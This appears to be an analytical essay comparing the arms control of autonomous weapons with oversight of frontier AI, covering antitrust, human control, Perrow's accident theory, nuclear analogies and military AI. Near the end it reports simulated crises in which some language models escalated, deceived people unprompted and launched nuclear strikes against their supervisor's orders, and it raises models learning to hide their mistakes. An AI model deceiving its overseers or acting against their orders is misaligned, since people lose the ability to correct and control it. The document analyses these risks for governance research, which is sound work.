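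Rivals can match each other's restraint only if they know about it, so announcing it helps, but an antitrust plaintiff can present the announcements as evidence of a pact. Courts generally want proof of an agreement, and a company that copies a competitor's public promise hasn't necessarily made one. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Altman doing something close to this when he promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Constantin adds that even an American antitrust waiver would leave a problem in Europe, where the companies have nobody to ask for one.

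Few people outside the companies want a broad antitrust exemption. When the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect their lead against newcomers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some senators were more sympathetic. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year.

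In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum about exempting joint AI safety work from antitrust law (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

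Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private pact to pause, but it doesn't stop Congress from imposing the same pause on everyone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Foreign rivals are a more lasting difficulty, because an American statute can't control a Chinese company that sells nothing in the United States. Between countries, the problem looks much more like the weapons case. But each government could bind its own few developers by law, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the companies that matter, whereas the weapons talks have to satisfy 128 states.

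### One strike, or months of checks

Campaigners for meaningful human control want people to control each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with arguing that the law should require this. Under such a rule, a person makes one decision at a known moment, and nobody can undo a mistake.

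Overseeing a frontier model takes many people and many months. If one reviewer misses a fault, somebody else may catch it later, and the company can usually withdraw or retrain the model as long as nobody has stolen or published its weights. That makes a single failure much less harmful than a mistaken strike.

The same arrangement makes a decline in oversight harder to notice, because there is no single act, like firing without approval, that everyone would recognise as a violation. AI also does some of the checking and may miss the same faults as the system it checks, so ten checks may give much less protection than ten independent ones would.

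The contrast is weaker if people test and approve a type of weapon before it enters service, instead of approving each attack. A robotics professor and former US Navy pilot raised this alternative, "meaningful human certification", in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). The Pentagon's directive already relies heavily on approvals of this kind. A government that took this approach would be doing roughly what AI companies do, and its tests, like theirs, might not resemble real use.

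### Do complex systems defeat human control?

In 2019 Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, applied the history of nuclear arms control to military AI. He concluded that agreed norms and communities of experts could help, but that many systems would remain prone to accidents, so assurances of meaningful human control were "largely inadequate". If that is also true of frontier AI, the reviewers and stop buttons described so far offer much less protection than they appear to.

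*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) set out the reasoning a year earlier. It comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways the operators can't see and have to guess at. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in.

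Maas argued that AI systems have both features, and that the usual safeguards don't remove them:

- Nobody can fully trace how a trained network reaches its answers, or test it in every situation it will meet.
- It may act so fast that a person on the loop notices an error too late to stop it.
- Operators get used to trusting it and approve its mistakes out of habit, as he says the Patriot crews did.
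- Monitors and automatic cut-offs are extra parts, which can themselves fail in unexpected ways.

Maas also cited studies that found 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of software. Monitors are software too, and at that rate a monitor with 100,000 lines would contain 1,500 to 5,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which ones were harmful.

Maas allowed two exceptions. If a decision doesn't lead straight to something irreversible, a person has time to notice an error and stop it spreading. And if everyone involved wants the system to be safe, they will share what they learn from failures. He thought neither exception applied under competition, such as on a battlefield.

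Most AI research seems to fall under the first exception. A reviewer rejects faulty code hours before anyone relies on it, whereas the ship's crew in the earlier example had 17 seconds. His argument applies much better to agents that are already running. OpenAI gives its staff up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false. In that time, 1,000 agents that each act once every five seconds could take 360,000 actions.

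Commercial competition also differs from the battlefield Maas had in mind. He worried about unreliable data, ever faster reactions and enemies who deceive or hack the system. AI companies don't normally jam each other's research, but they face the same pressure to hurry, and Maas warned that races could make developers cut back on safety even when they were nominally committed to it. A company can counter this pressure by adding delays, as Anthropic does by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. Maas advised making systems less tightly coupled and easier to understand, and limiting their speed or autonomy in unfamiliar settings. He warned that otherwise the person in the loop might serve mainly as someone to blame.

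Perrow's critics looked for organisations that run dangerous technology and still avoid disasters. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began this research, and Dietterich (2018) draws on it in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He concludes that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as one of these "high-reliability organizations". The best-known examples are aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where staff treat small errors as warnings and junior people can halt an operation. This seems a fair answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it is less reassuring for AI companies because, unlike air traffic controllers, they have rivals trying to do the same work faster.

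Maas also feared that people would get few warnings because near-misses in opaque systems would be hard to notice. OpenAI noticed both of its incidents in 2026 and responded to each by stopping some work and tightening its controls. This is evidence against his view, although we can't know how many near-misses went unnoticed.

### Whether the law already covers it

People who want to restrict autonomous weapons can start from laws of war that nearly every government accepts. AI developers have no comparable worldwide rules, and no treaty specifies what tests a model must pass or who must be able to stop it.

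The AI problem is harder because governments have to build almost everything from scratch. But the existing law on weapons also gave the United States and Russia their main argument against new rules, which was that the old ones were enough. No government can credibly make that argument about training frontier models.

The laws of war do not guarantee human control either. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the American defence think tank CNAS, concludes that armies could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in some limited situations, for example against undersea military targets where there are no civilians. The law mostly concerns whom an attack harms, so an unsupervised attack can comply with it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, adds that these weapons may fail in unforeseen ways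 that the laws of war do not cover. One example is a weapon that kills its own side's mechanics in peacetime. In such cases a weapons developer, much like an AI company, answers only to ordinary law and its government's regulations.

### Are nuclear or biological weapons a better guide?

Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison for AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from them and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Governments built nuclear weapons for one purpose, while private companies build AI for almost everything. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Hiroshima also gave governments a shared idea of the danger, which they don't have about AI. Lamberth and Scharre similarly compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which nobody would try to control as weapons. Scharre also argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that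 military competition over AI doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race, though he thought it could still leave people with less control over war.

The pace of development differs as well. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear weapons developed over decades, whereas AI may have changed substantially before diplomats finish negotiating about it. They still use the nuclear case because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements they could verify.

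Arms control may not be worth imitating. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, describes treaties that have collapsed and stalled talks to replace them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges this but thinks some older ideas are still useful. One, from the Cold War, is for a single power to make a voluntary concession and keep trying to persuade the others to return it. He thinks the EU is the most likely to try this with AI, partly because it is behind and would benefit if everyone slowed down.

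Hatz replies to the doubters that a comparison can teach something by failing. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Whether or not chips are like uranium, China could easily see an American proposal on AI the same way if it came with permanent limits on China's chip supply.

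Biological weapons resemble frontier AI more closely in one respect, since an escaped germ can infect its makers first. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, credit the 1972 treaty banning these weapons partly to pressure from scientists and public health organisations, and argue that fear of the worst outcomes can get governments to act. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then, despite the risk to its own people, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people in the city, and the programme continued. That is a reason to doubt that the risk of being the first victims will make AI companies keep oversight.

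### Where the two cases merge

The comparison treats autonomous weapons and advanced AI as separate technologies, but they are becoming less separate. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships in which defence contractors use frontier models from AI companies. They also describe an American plan to connect sensors and forces across the whole military, including the system that commands nuclear forces, and use AI to interpret the incoming information for commanders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether such models could also fire weapons.

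Researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. In one experiment that Fujimoto and Benz cite, all five models tended to escalate, and with most of them a few runs ended in violence or the use of nuclear weapons. A later study of 12 models found that some deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models that reasoned better were no safer. These were games played by models that are now well out of date, so the results don't predict what current systems would do, but they are a reason to test those systems before an army relies on them.

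When an army uses a general-purpose model, control of the weapon depends on checks that a company made months earlier. An officer approving a strike can ask whether the target is right, but cannot discover whether the model learned during training to hide its mistakes. If several armies buy from the same two or three companies, they may also acquire the same fault. Maas recommended using a variety of AI designs so that one error could not spread everywhere, but that is difficult with so few suppliers.

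The legal rules for an AI model don't carry over between civilian and military use. Europe's AI Act exempts systems used purely for military purposes, and the laws of war apply to the attack and the weapon, not to how a company trained the software inside it. A military lawyer who reviews the finished weapon may never see the developer's test results.
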